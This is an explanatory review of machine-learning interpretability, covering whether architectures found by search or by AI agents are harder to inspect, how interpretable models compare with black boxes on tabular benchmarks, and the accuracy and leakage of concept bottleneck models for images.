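The experiment can't show whether searched networks are harder to inspect than hand-built ones, because it compares searches only with each other. The low scores after the accuracy-only search suggest that pursuing accuracy alone makes the classes harder to tell apart inside the network. Human designers have mostly pursued accuracy too, so their networks might score just as low. The high-scoring networks also had fewer weights, so size may have affected the scores.

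No one checked whether people understand high-scoring networks better. Carmichael and colleagues instead mislabelled a fifth of the images and had a program look for them by comparing each image's activations with the class averages. When the program flagged the most suspicious fifth of the images, it found about 20% more of the errors with high-scoring networks. That is useful for cleaning data, but the program relied on much the same distances as the score, which gave high-scoring networks an advantage.

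Tests without people can also rank methods wrongly. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared methods that highlight the important pixels in photographs of faces. The method that least helped people recognise emotions from those pixels sometimes ranked best when a model did the task instead. Carmichael and colleagues also warn that a designer could raise introspectability by adding blocks that don't affect the prediction.

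### What searched layouts look like

A network found by search can look odd in a diagram and still follow a pattern that people can describe. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells from five popular searches. Nearly all were about as wide and shallow as their search spaces allowed. The cell from a search called DARTS, for example, has four intermediate steps, each combining two earlier results. Three take both results directly from the cell's inputs. The fourth takes one from an input and one from another step, so the longest route through the cell has only three connections.

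Shu and colleagues then asked why searches favour such cells. They trained the DARTS cell alongside versions with random connections, and the original learned fastest and most steadily. At a high learning rate, one of the deeper versions failed to learn at all. Changing the operations while keeping the connections barely changed the training speed. Most searches judge candidates long before training finishes, so a network that learns quickly looks better than one that would overtake it later. When fully trained, the wide and shallow cells did not necessarily do better on new data than others from the same search space. The strange layout therefore came partly from judging candidates early, which nobody could have discovered from the finished network alone.

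The choice of operations is more conventional. Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, examined benchmarks that record the accuracy of every network in a search space. Convolutions made up 84% of the operations in the ten best cells of NAS-Bench-101, and the best cell contained only convolutions. In NAS-Bench-201, the space that XNAS used, they made up 77% of the operations in the top cells. Most of those cells also had a skip connection, which carries data past other operations unchanged, from the cell's input to its output. Skip connections of this kind are the main feature of the hand-built ResNet, so a good search in these spaces mostly produces designs like those people already build.

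Ru, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) argue in *Neural Architecture Generator Optimization* that architecture search had produced no conceptually new structures by 2020 because designers of the search spaces fixed the overall wiring and let programs vary only the details. They instead search for the settings of a program that wires networks at random. Eight settings control three levels of nested graphs, and the expanded search space contains more than $4 \times 10^{56}$ networks. Networks from the same settings performed similarly.

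A person can read the eight settings, but there is no reason for any particular connection in a network, because the program drew it at random. If another draw would have worked about as well, someone who can't explain the wiring hasn't missed anything important. A puzzling diagram may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand.

### Layout and learned weights

Most of a deep network's opacity lies in its learned weights, which is the main objection to blaming search. Six choices completely describe the cell in the XNAS space, but a single convolution in that cell, with 3 × 3 filters, 16 input channels and 16 output channels, has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights. The layout shows where the convolution is, but only the weights determine whether it responds to edges, fur or a pattern that has no name. A hand-built network of the same size has about as many weights, which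 are also learned rather than chosen by its designer.

*A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes hand-designed image networks as black boxes. It reports that some researchers used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs, to search for networks that people can follow. One evolved model decided whether a hand was open or closed from the lowest pixel value in a certain area of the image. The evolved models were all shallow, while the most successful networks are deep. Still, the evolved models show that a searched model can be easier to read than a typical hand-built network if the search space consists of readable parts.

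Recent evidence suggests that training greatly affects how interpretable a network is. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested six vision transformers, image networks built on the same basic design as most language models. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate models that break a network's activations down into features, and asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would respond and to describe what it represents. Across 13,400 responses from 377 people, the foundation models were consistently less interpretable than the label-trained networks of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark the researchers examined.

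All six networks share a basic layout, so differences in training are the most likely explanation, although the networks may also differ in details of design. Training could also easily confound a comparison of searched and hand-built networks, because a different training recipe might account for the whole difference between them.

However, a network's layout influences which patterns its weights learn. Carmichael and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks by a common recipe, and the scores varied widely even without the extra reward in training. A search could therefore in principle favour layouts whose weights are unusually hard to interpret. Researchers would have to measure the trained networks to find out, because the diagrams can't show it.

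### Tools made for standard designs

Even if the weights are the main problem, a searched network could be harder to inspect because the available tools don't fit it. How far this is true depends on how much a tool relies on the network's internals. LIME and SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so they work on any layout. Sparse autoencoders and tests with reference images need activations, which every network has, but the researcher must decide which activations to examine.

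Other tools depend on a specific mechanism. In a standard transformer, attention assigns each word a set of weights over the other words, and researchers can plot these weights to see which words the network combined. Many newer designs replace these weights with a running summary of the text. The plot has no direct equivalent in those designs, so researchers have to adapt the tool or invent another.

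An inspection tool can run without errors on a network with gates and still give misleading results. A gate is a learned multiplier, often between 0 and 1, that controls how much of a signal passes on. Suppose one branch of a network has an activation of 5 and its gate is at 0.02. The branch contributes 0.1 to the next step, so a tool that reads the activation before the gate overstates the branch's effect by a factor of 50. Reading the value after the gate solves the problem, but the user has to know that the gate exists.

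This difficulty comes from the design being new, so a new hand-built design causes it too at first. If many teams adopt the design, they share the work of adapting the tools and learn its quirks. But a network that a search produced for one company's task may never have a second user. Researchers have to test how well a tool made for transformers works on each new design, because a good result with one doesn't guarantee a good result with the next.

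### Networks designed by agents

Agents don't choose from a fixed set of options, so their networks could depart further from familiar designs than those of older searches.

The largest example so far concerns language models. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system of agents that proposes new kinds of linear attention, writes the code, trains the networks and analyses the results. It ran 1,773 experiments on small networks and retested about 150 of the designs at a larger size, where 105 achieved state-of-the-art results. Xu and colleagues scaled up five designs further, to 1.3 billion weights, and the best beat the hand-built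 DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy benchmarks. Mamba2, the strongest hand-built competitor, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

The parts of these networks are mostly familiar. According to a language model that classified the components in all the design proposals, the 105 best designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions and seldom used exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. The model also attributed 48.6% of the ideas in those designs to published human research, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to neither. These percentages depend on the model's judgement, but they fit the published descriptions of the top five designs.

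The combinations are more elaborate than the parts. One finalist, PathGateFusionNet, first sets how much of the signal to copy directly, then divides the rest among branches for short-range context, long-range context and memory. The division changes with the input, so anyone explaining a prediction has to know which branches were active for each word. The extra machinery also raised hardware requirements, with the five finalists needing 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 for DeltaNet.

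Other systems leave a clearer record of how a design came about. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, introduced AgentNAS, in which a language model designs a first network and divides it into named slots, each with several alternative modules. A conventional search then chooses among the alternatives. AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks. Because the slots have names, a person can list what the search changed. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the search replaced the modules in the third and fourth stages and added two small operations early in the network. Jeong and colleagues included slots for such additions because searched networks often contain parts that a human designer would not add.

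They could also explain some of the changes. One task was to predict the result of a chess game from a board position. Three language models proposed very different first networks. Two had no gates, and the search added them. The third had a separate branch with its own gate for each type of piece, and the search replaced those gates with a single one where the branches meet. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the search supplies what the first design lacks. This is a reasonable interpretation of the before-and-after diagrams, and someone could check it by removing the gates and retraining.

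But some changes may have no such explanation. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks, and the search step improved test results significantly on only three. On two others, it improved the median validation error but not the test error. Someone trying to explain those changes might invent a reason when they only happened to fit the validation data.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a family tree of complete networks. One agent proposes a change to an existing design, another writes the code, and the result becomes a new branch, whether or not it is an improvement. The best network for CIFAR-10 had 7.03 million weights and a test error of 2.05%, and a smaller one had 2.25 million weights and an error of 2.38%. An engineer can trace the final design back to an early one and see what each step changed and how the score moved. But the steps don't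 each have a separate, fixed value. Accuracy sometimes fell before it rose again, so a change that looks harmful in the record may have contributed to a later gain.

### When the choice of design is a choice of weights

Agents that appear to design networks may mostly be choosing among existing ones. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents built detectors of car crashes in dashcam video. The agents could pair any of six backbones, large networks that others had already trained, with any of five types of smaller network that process the sequence of frames, and they also chose the training settings. Li reports that the choice of pair explained 94% of the variation in performance, and takes this as evidence that the agents did more than tune hyperparameters.

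That percentage comes from 838 runs in groups of very unequal size. With ten runs from each group, the share fell to 50%. Among runs that used the most successful backbone, V-JEPA 2, the type of smaller network explained only 3.5%. The choice of backbone therefore mattered most, and the agents kept each backbone's weights frozen. Each backbone comes with its own layout, weights and earlier training, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most of the difficulty in inspecting the winning detector would come from V-JEPA 2, which people designed.

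In the same project, some configuration files described networks that were never built. For part of the 27 days, the files specified that the detector should combine frames by attention, but the code always took a plain average. The code also ignored the setting for the training loss. Such bugs affected about 8,975 experiments before people found them. An engineer who read only the configurations would have misdescribed the networks. This differs from an agent misreporting its own work, because the agents hadn't detected the mismatch either.

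### Principles that people can extract

Even if nobody can follow a searched network in detail, people may learn from it how to build others. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (2022) presents a tool that places similar networks close together on a map. Experts said that design principles usually come from comparing two groups of networks with different accuracy. One expert concluded from such a comparison that normalising the data before the attention step, rather than after it, generally helps classification. *Building Optimal Neural Architectures using Interpretable Knowledge* (Mills, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates these comparisons. It learns an importance score for each module from a fairly small set of tested networks, and engineers can then assemble a good network from high-scoring modules without a further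 search.

Design rules are more convincing if they work outside the networks they were drawn from. ASI-ARCH summarised its 105 best designs, all based on DeltaNet, as rules about routing, gating and stability, then applied the rules to three other families of language model. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, the family most similar to DeltaNet, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The two smaller gains are weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues report a selected variant for each family, and the best of several attempts can score slightly higher by luck.

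Li's project gives a reason not to turn the winner of one search into a general rule. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, won the search, which suggests that a task about motion needs a backbone trained on video. But on a second set of crash videos, from different vehicles and cameras, SigLIP2, which works on single images, did better on average, though this second test had only 31 runs.

These principles concern accuracy, and a rule such as "add a gate where branches meet" doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer. But the gate can help an investigator decide where to look. If a router gives the long-range branch a weight of 0.7 for some word, the investigator can examine that branch first. They would still need to work out what the branch computes, which depends on its learned weights.

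ASI-ARCH's results would also suit the missing comparison. Xu and colleagues have released the code for all 105 designs and tested their five finalists alongside hand-built networks of the same size. The networks' average accuracies were within about 1.5 points of one another. Researchers could train sparse autoencoders on each network, ask people what the features represent, and see whether the features are harder to interpret in the agents' designs than in DeltaNet and Mamba2.

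## Can interpretable models match black boxes on tables of data?

Several large experiments bear on Rudin's claim that readable models can predict as well as black boxes on most tables with noisy outcomes. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the experiments compare models in different ways.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both kinds of model must be tested on the same data, which is hard to arrange. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks for *TabArena*. Different benchmarks often used the same name for versions of a dataset with different columns, preprocessing or even outcomes to predict, so many comparisons between benchmarks were invalid. After removing duplicates, tables made from images, artificial data and other unsuitable cases, they kept 51 datasets.

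A fair comparison also requires equal effort in tuning the interpretable model and the black box. If an analyst tries 200 settings for XGBoost and one for an additive model, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the extra tuning. Ensembling should be matched too, because averaging several versions of a model usually makes it more accurate.

"Without losing accuracy" also needs a margin. Let $L_I(d)$ be the loss of the readable model on dataset $d$ and $L_B(d)$ the loss of the black box. The readable model matches the black box on that dataset if

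$$L_I(d) - L_B(d) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest loss of accuracy the bank would accept, chosen before it sees the results. The test must be large enough to detect such a difference. If 90 of 300 test loans defaulted, an AUC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Testing both models on the same loans removes some of this noise, but a single test of that size is still weak evidence about a margin of 0.01.

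An average over many datasets can hide how a readable model would do on a bank's own data. Suppose a readable model matches the black box on nine datasets, but its error rate is ten percentage points higher on the tenth. Its average disadvantage is one point, the same as if it were one point worse on every dataset. In the first case, most users could switch to the readable model without losing accuracy, and the user with the tenth dataset would notice the problem in testing. A fair report therefore gives results for each dataset as well as the average.

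### A first test inside an AutoML system

In *Automated Machine Learning for Studying the Trade-off Between Predictive Accuracy and Interpretability*, Freitas (2019) used Auto-WEKA to compare interpretable models with black boxes. Auto-WEKA's list of algorithms includes both kinds, and it returns an interpretable model only when that model scores best.

Freitas sorted the resulting models into three groups. White boxes were single models of six readable types: decision trees, if-then rules, decision tables, Bayesian networks, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. Grey boxes were ensembles of white boxes, such as random forests, which people can partly interpret by measuring the importance of each input. Everything else, including neural networks, was a black box.

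Auto-WEKA ran ten times on each of 16 datasets, five times for 5 hours and five times for 20 hours, with a different random start each time. Of the 160 runs, 78 returned an ensemble, usually a grey box, and 52 returned a white box. Freitas then compared the best white box from each set of five runs with the best model of any other kind, using AUC on test data.

| Result for the best white box | 5-hour runs | 20-hour runs |
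|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the best other model | 4 datasets | 7 datasets |
| Behind by less than 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| Behind by more than 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| No white box returned | 6 | 4 |

With a margin of 0.01, a user would have chosen the white box on 8 datasets after the shorter runs and on 10 after the longer ones. The largest losses were on the artificial dataset Madelon, where the white box was behind by 0.08 and 0.048.

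The last row of the table is hard to interpret because, when no run returned a white box, Freitas gave the white boxes an AUC of zero in the significance test, although even random guessing scores 0.5. On this test, the other models did significantly better in the 5-hour runs (p = 0.035) but not in the 20-hour runs (p = 0.28). It would have been better to run Auto-WEKA again with only white boxes on its list and measure how far behind they were, because white boxes may still perform well on a table where no run returned one. None of the ten runs on the German credit table returned a white box, yet logistic regressions were among the near-best models that Ewald and colleagues later found for that table.

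Some of the white boxes' wins are also less useful than they look. Three of their seven wins in the longer runs were on images stored as tables of pixels. A nearest-neighbour method using 256 columns won on one of these, and a simple Bayesian model using 3,072 won on another. Few people could explain a prediction from either. Freitas acknowledges that a model can be of a readable type and still be hard to read.

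The results also varied a good deal between runs. On the Convex dataset, the best random forest had an AUC of 0.844 after 5 hours, but the best one from the 20-hour runs reached only 0.584. Auto-WEKA's list also predates both XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine, so the experiment didn't test black boxes or interpretable models at their current strength.

### Additive models and common black boxes

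Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested newer readable models by comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tables. They tuned the models with cross-validation in 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and table. They also examined the additive models' plots to judge how easy they were to interpret, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tables.

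This conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which a more readable model always predicts worse. A few tables where an additive model does as well as the black boxes are enough to refute that. Black boxes could still predict better on most tables, and a bank would need to know the size of the gap on each table to decide whether to give up its black box. The team also had an interest in the result, since three of its six members had earlier helped to invent IGANN, an additive model in which a neural network learns the curves.

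### Which readable models predict best

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of readable models. They used 216 real tables from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, with 137 for regression and 79 for classification into two classes. They count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but only 12 different kinds of model, because four appear in both lists. Each had up to 50 tuning trials per setting, and the tuning ranges kept models fairly small, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to six levels.

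A bank can use the comparison to decide which interpretable model to try. But because the comparison includes no black boxes, the bank can't use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model instead of a black box.

In regression, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit equation, came next, together with IGANN and a regression on squares and products of the columns. Ordinary linear models did worst. In a direct comparison, the boosting machine's scores were not significantly different from those of symbolic regression. This is a good result for symbolic regression, because a person can write down its equation, while each of the boosting machine's curves needs a plot.

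Symbolic regression did especially well on small tables and on tables with strongly curved relationships, but it fell behind on tables with many rows. Longer searches did not help, and the equations stayed short however much data there was. Billa and colleagues suspect that the program's bias toward short equations kept it from using finer patterns that the extra rows revealed.

In classification, the boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, the simplest kind of Bayesian network, did poorly. The other methods had no consistent order. Billa and colleagues tried to use properties of the table, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked fairly well for regression but hardly at all for classification. A bank that wants to predict defaults therefore has to try several readable models, which an AutoML tool can do for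 it.

IGANN was the slowest method in classification and ranked below the boosting machine in regression. IGANN's inventors had earlier reported the opposite order for accuracy. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, because the earlier comparison had set the boosting machine's number of pair terms to zero.

The experiment also included GOSDT, a program Rudin helped develop that searches for provably optimal small trees. Its trees were much smaller than those from the ordinary method and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. "Optimal" means optimal for the training data after the program has turned every column into yes-or-no questions, so an optimal tree may not predict best on new cases.

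GOSDT was also sensitive to classes of very unequal size, probably because it penalizes a tree for each end point. If only 5% of borrowers default, a tree that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time, so extra branches to find the defaulters may not reduce the error enough to offset the penalty. A tree that misses the defaulters scores badly on F1, the measure Billa and colleagues used, which rewards finding the positive cases and avoiding false alarms. This is a weakness for a lender, although GOSDT's trees still did about as well as ordinary ones overall.

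Models may also face cases unlike those they learned from. In one test, Billa and colleagues trained models without a quarter of the range of outcomes, then tested them on that quarter. The boosting machine, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking, while decision trees and the regression on squares and products fell.

### Where the best readable model stands among black boxes

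TabArena makes the comparison that Billa and colleagues left out. It is a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new models appear. At its launch in 2025, it covered 38 classification and 13 regression datasets, each with about 500 to 250,000 training rows. It tested most models, including the explainable boosting machine, with their default settings and 200 random ones, and evaluated each setting with eight rounds of cross-validation. The boosting machine's own developers supplied the range of settings to search, so its results are unlikely to reflect careless tuning. But several of the benchmark's makers disclose that they helped develop competing black boxes.

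The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected share of datasets on which A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so the leaderboard also reports how far each model is from the best one. The documentation for evaluma, a package that ranks models, defines this measure in *Distance from the Best* as the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each dataset. Lennart Purucker posted the full launch results in *New LBs*. In the table below, every model except AutoGluon is an ensemble of its own tuned versions.

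| Model | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Error reduction needed, classification | Error reduction needed, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon (4-hour AutoML run) | 1,573 | 1,795 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,552 | 1,766 | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,537 | 1,609 | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,452 | 1,496 | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,356 | 1,136 | 14.9% | 13.7% |
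| Random forest | 1,214 | 1,203 | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 998 | 489 | 29.2% | 35.4% |

In classification, the explainable boosting machine was clearly better than logistic regression and random forests but behind modern boosted trees. Its rating implies that LightGBM would beat it on about 74% of datasets. In regression, it was behind even random forests, and LightGBM would beat it on about 94% of datasets. It still led the readable models in regression, with a very large lead over linear regression, so a ranking of readable models alone could easily give a user too good an impression of it.

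The typical gap in classification was small. On the median dataset, the boosting machine needed to reduce its error by 8.2% to match the best of 45 entries, and LightGBM needed 5.1%. For two classes, the error is one minus the AUC, so an 8.2% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.900 to about 0.908. The boosting machine's average of 14.9% is much higher than its median because it did far worse on some datasets. In regression its median was 12.5%, close to the average, so the disadvantage there was widespread. If its predictions were typically wrong by 1,000 euros, the best model's would be wrong by 875.

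A few results were exceptions. The explainable boosting machine, with its default settings, was the best of all 45 entries on one of the 38 classification datasets. The tuned ensemble came second on one regression dataset.

### The lead of tabular foundation models

Since then, the best black boxes have moved further ahead. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. TabPFN is the best-known family. A bank can give such a model its table of past loans together with the new applications, and the model predicts the new outcomes in a single pass, without having to fit new weights to the bank's loans.

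Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page on a site that tracks benchmarks, has a copy of the TabArena leaderboard from June 2026. AutoGluon had a rating of 1,695 after a four-hour run, and TabPFN-3 had 1,673 with no tuning, which is too close to rank one above the other. LightGBM had 1,433, the explainable boosting machine 1,272 and linear models 962. At these ratings, the explainable boosting machine would lose to TabPFN-3 on about 91% of datasets and to LightGBM on about 72%.

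The gap between LightGBM and the boosting machine narrowed from 234 Elo points at launch to 161 in this copy. That doesn't show exactly how much the boosting machine improved, because Elo ratings depend on the other models in the comparison, and stronger ones had joined. LightGBM's rating fell by 93 points while its published training and prediction times stayed the same, which suggests that its results had not changed.

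TabPFN-3, a foundation model for tables of data, needs no search over settings, so the head of credit doesn't have to read a long log or justify a choice among hundreds of configurations. That makes the process simpler to describe than an AutoML run. But the model is much harder to follow than an additive one, because its prediction for one applicant depends on both the network's weights and the whole table of past loans.

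*When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a 2026 post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports that the newest foundation models won on about 83% of the 189 classification datasets in another benchmark, TabBench V2. Boosted trees tended to do better on fairly small tables with many categorical columns, and on two-class tables with more than about 44,000 rows. Many lenders' tables fit one of these descriptions, but the benchmark included neither logistic regression nor any additive model, so it can't show how a readable model does on them.

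### Why the results differ

Tuning can determine whether interpretable models or black boxes appear to perform better. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, had an Elo rating of 1,265 on TabArena's classification datasets at launch, slightly above XGBoost (1,253) and well above LightGBM (1,198). Tuning and ensembling added 91 points to the explainable boosting machine's rating, 199 to XGBoost's and 339 to LightGBM's, which put both black boxes ahead. CatBoost, another kind of boosted trees, was far ahead of all three even with default settings, at 1,454.

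In the same results, ranking the models by wins gives a different order from ranking them by error. The default boosting machine had the highest rating of the three, but its error would have to fall by an average of 16.6% to match the best model, compared with 14.1% for XGBoost and 15.4% for LightGBM. It won slightly more often but was further behind when it lost. A user who plans to use one type of model on many tables might therefore prefer XGBoost, while a bank with a single table can test both on it.

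Ensembling mainly benefits neural networks. On the classification datasets, it reduced the average gap to the best model from 12.0% to 8.2% for the neural network RealMLP, from 10.6% to 9.8% for LightGBM and from 15.6% to 14.9% for the explainable boosting machine. Erickson and colleagues note that CatBoost, which finished fourth or fifth with ensembling, ranks first among single models. The measured performance gap between interpretable models and the best black boxes is therefore larger when the comparison allows ensembles.

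Ensembling may also make the explainable boosting machine harder to read. Even with one choice of settings, TabArena combines eight versions of a model, each trained on a different part of the data. In classification, if the software averages the versions' probabilities instead of their scores, as is common, the combined model is no longer additive. In that case, the explainable boosting machine got its highest rating in a form that a person can't fully read from its curves.

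Additive models also do worse on some tables because of interactions between inputs. The explainable boosting machine can include terms for pairs of inputs but not for three inputs together. Suppose the outcome is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where each input is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average outcome is zero whatever the values of any two inputs, so no curve or pair term helps. Boosted trees can learn the pattern. Real tables are seldom this extreme, but many contain some interactions of this kind, and a larger table gives a flexible model more evidence of them.

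Feature construction can supply a missing interaction. If risk depends on the ratio of two columns and on a third column, an analyst or an agent can add the ratio as a new column, and the additive model then needs only a pair term. TabArena tested models without new features and warns that such features could change the ranking. Its results therefore don't rule out Rudin's claim, since Rudin expects people to improve the data as they work with a readable model. But black boxes can use the new columns too, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the gap would shrink.

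The results of such comparisons also depend on which readable models they include. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets* (Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik, 2024) compared 20 models on 111 tables but included no modern additive model. AutoGluon was best on 39 tables, linear models and symbolic regression on three each, and a single decision tree on one. These readable models ranked between about 12th and 15th on average, so a user who looked only at averages would have rejected them even for the seven tables where one of them was best.

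Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, looked for a gradual trade-off within each group of models instead of comparing the best model from each group. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They ordered the models from easiest to hardest to interpret, first by type and then by number of parameters. For most types, they fitted a small version, a large version and a tuned one.

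Among readable models, those that were harder to read tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between difficulty and accuracy. Each step up the difficulty scale went with a rise of about 0.004 in the share of variation explained, so ten steps would add about four percentage points. Black boxes showed no such relationship (−0.05), although Obster and colleagues found a weak one when they considered only tuned models (0.20).

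This trade-off is compatible with Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion. A straight line can't represent traffic that rises with temperature and then falls on very hot days, so a more flexible readable model gains accuracy. Once a model is flexible enough, further complexity may add little accuracy. Some of the small versions were deliberately simple, which made a trade-off more likely to appear. The data cover only bicycle traffic, and the ranking of the models by interpretability depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

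For a bank that predicts defaults, the most relevant evidence is TabArena's classification results, together with Ewald and colleagues' finding that logistic regressions are near-best on two credit tables. These results suggest that a good additive model often comes close to boosted trees but falls well short on some tables. The bank can find out which is true for its own loans by tuning both kinds of model on them. The best foundation models are harder to match, and on most tables the explainable boosting machine doesn't match them.

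### Additive models with hundreds of inputs

The explainable boosting machine can also become hard to read. With 300 columns, it may have 300 curves, plus a plot for each pair term. An auditor who spent half a minute on each curve would need two and a half hours to view them all, and would also have to remember what they showed. Obster and colleagues similarly note that a linear model with one input is much easier to interpret than one with a thousand.

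A single prediction is easier to explain than the whole model, because the model's score is an exact sum of contributions from its inputs. A loan officer can sort the contributions and read the ten largest. But if the other 290 inputs each add 0.01 in the same direction, together they add 2.9, which could outweigh those ten. The officer's list would then be accurate but leave out most of the reason for the decision.

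Closely related columns cause a different problem. Suppose a table contains two nearly identical measures of income, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sums $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ give nearly the same predictions, but in the second sum, risk appears to rise with one measure and fall with the other. Someone who looked only at the curve for $x_2$ in that sum could get wrong whether higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk. Wide tables tend to contain many closely related columns.

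Extra columns can also reduce accuracy. In Billa and colleagues' regression tests, the explainable boosting machine, IGANN and the regression on squares and products all did worse on tables with many columns. The number of possible terms in the last of these grows quickly, with 100 columns producing 5,150 terms before the program starts to remove any. Removing unhelpful columns first may therefore make a model both easier to interpret and more accurate, although removing too many can reduce accuracy, as it did for the smallest of Schneider and colleagues' ozone models.

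Symbolic regression handled wide tables better because the program first selects a limited number of columns and then looks for a short equation. It may be a better choice than an additive model for predicting a number from hundreds of columns if people have to read the result. Billa and colleagues did not test it on classification, so it is unclear whether it would predict defaults as well.

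## Can interpretable models replace deep networks for images and text?

Additive models do well on tables partly because each column means something by itself. A loan officer can learn from a curve for income, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel isn't much use to anyone, because a slight camera movement can change what that pixel shows from a cat's ear to the wall behind it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, while pixels and words depend on their order and their neighbours. A model that treats each input separately can't use that structure.

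An additive model predicts badly from individual words or pixels because it cannot account for how they combine. Suppose one scores film reviews by the words they contain. If "good" scores two points more than "bad", then "not good" must also score two points more than "not bad", because "not" adds the same amount to both. Yet "not bad" is the more favourable phrase. A term for each pair of words would solve this case, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising an ear requires considering many more than two pixels together.

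The main substitutes therefore keep a deep network but make part of its computation readable. They differ in which part they make readable and in the drawbacks of doing so.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A deep network first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red breast". A simpler model, often a linear one, then predicts the label from those scores alone. A person can see which concepts led to the prediction. If the network missed a curved beak, the person can correct that score and rerun the second step. The first step remains a black box, so the person can't see how the network arrived at its scores.

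Early versions learned from images that people had labelled with concepts. Very few real datasets have such labels, which makes these models hard to train and test, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters*. Many newer versions get their concepts from a language model and use a vision-language model to score how well the text of each concept matches an image.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy concept models lose compared with a linear classifier attached directly to the same pretrained image network. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the direct classifier was right 91.3% of the time and a plain concept model 82.3%. Training the concept model to imitate the direct classifier's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On Places365, a harder set of scenes, a concept model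 trained the same way reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the direct classifier.

Better components nearly eliminated the accuracy gap on ImageNet100. The concept model reached 90.1% with a different vision-language model and the same image network. It reached 96.1% with the strongest image network tested, which scored 96.6% without the bottleneck. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method that selects a small set of concepts automatically, matched the black box it learned from on most of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on two others.

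However, high accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings such as "yeoxs", and a common type of concept model still scored above 85% on ImageNet100. This type calculates its concept scores as $W_c z$, where $z$ is the image network's output, and its prediction as $W_f W_c z$. Because the product of the two matrices is a single matrix, the model can behave like the direct classifier whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the calculation of the concept scores, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

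### Information that the concept names leave out

The main criticism of concept models is leakage, meaning that a concept's score carries information about more than that concept. Suppose the score for "red breast" is always 0.90 for one species and 0.93 for another. The second step can use this difference to tell the species apart, while a person reading the scores learns only that both birds have red breasts. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes such differences. But the network could still recognise the species from the whole image and then mark the concepts typical of that species as present, whether or not they are visible.

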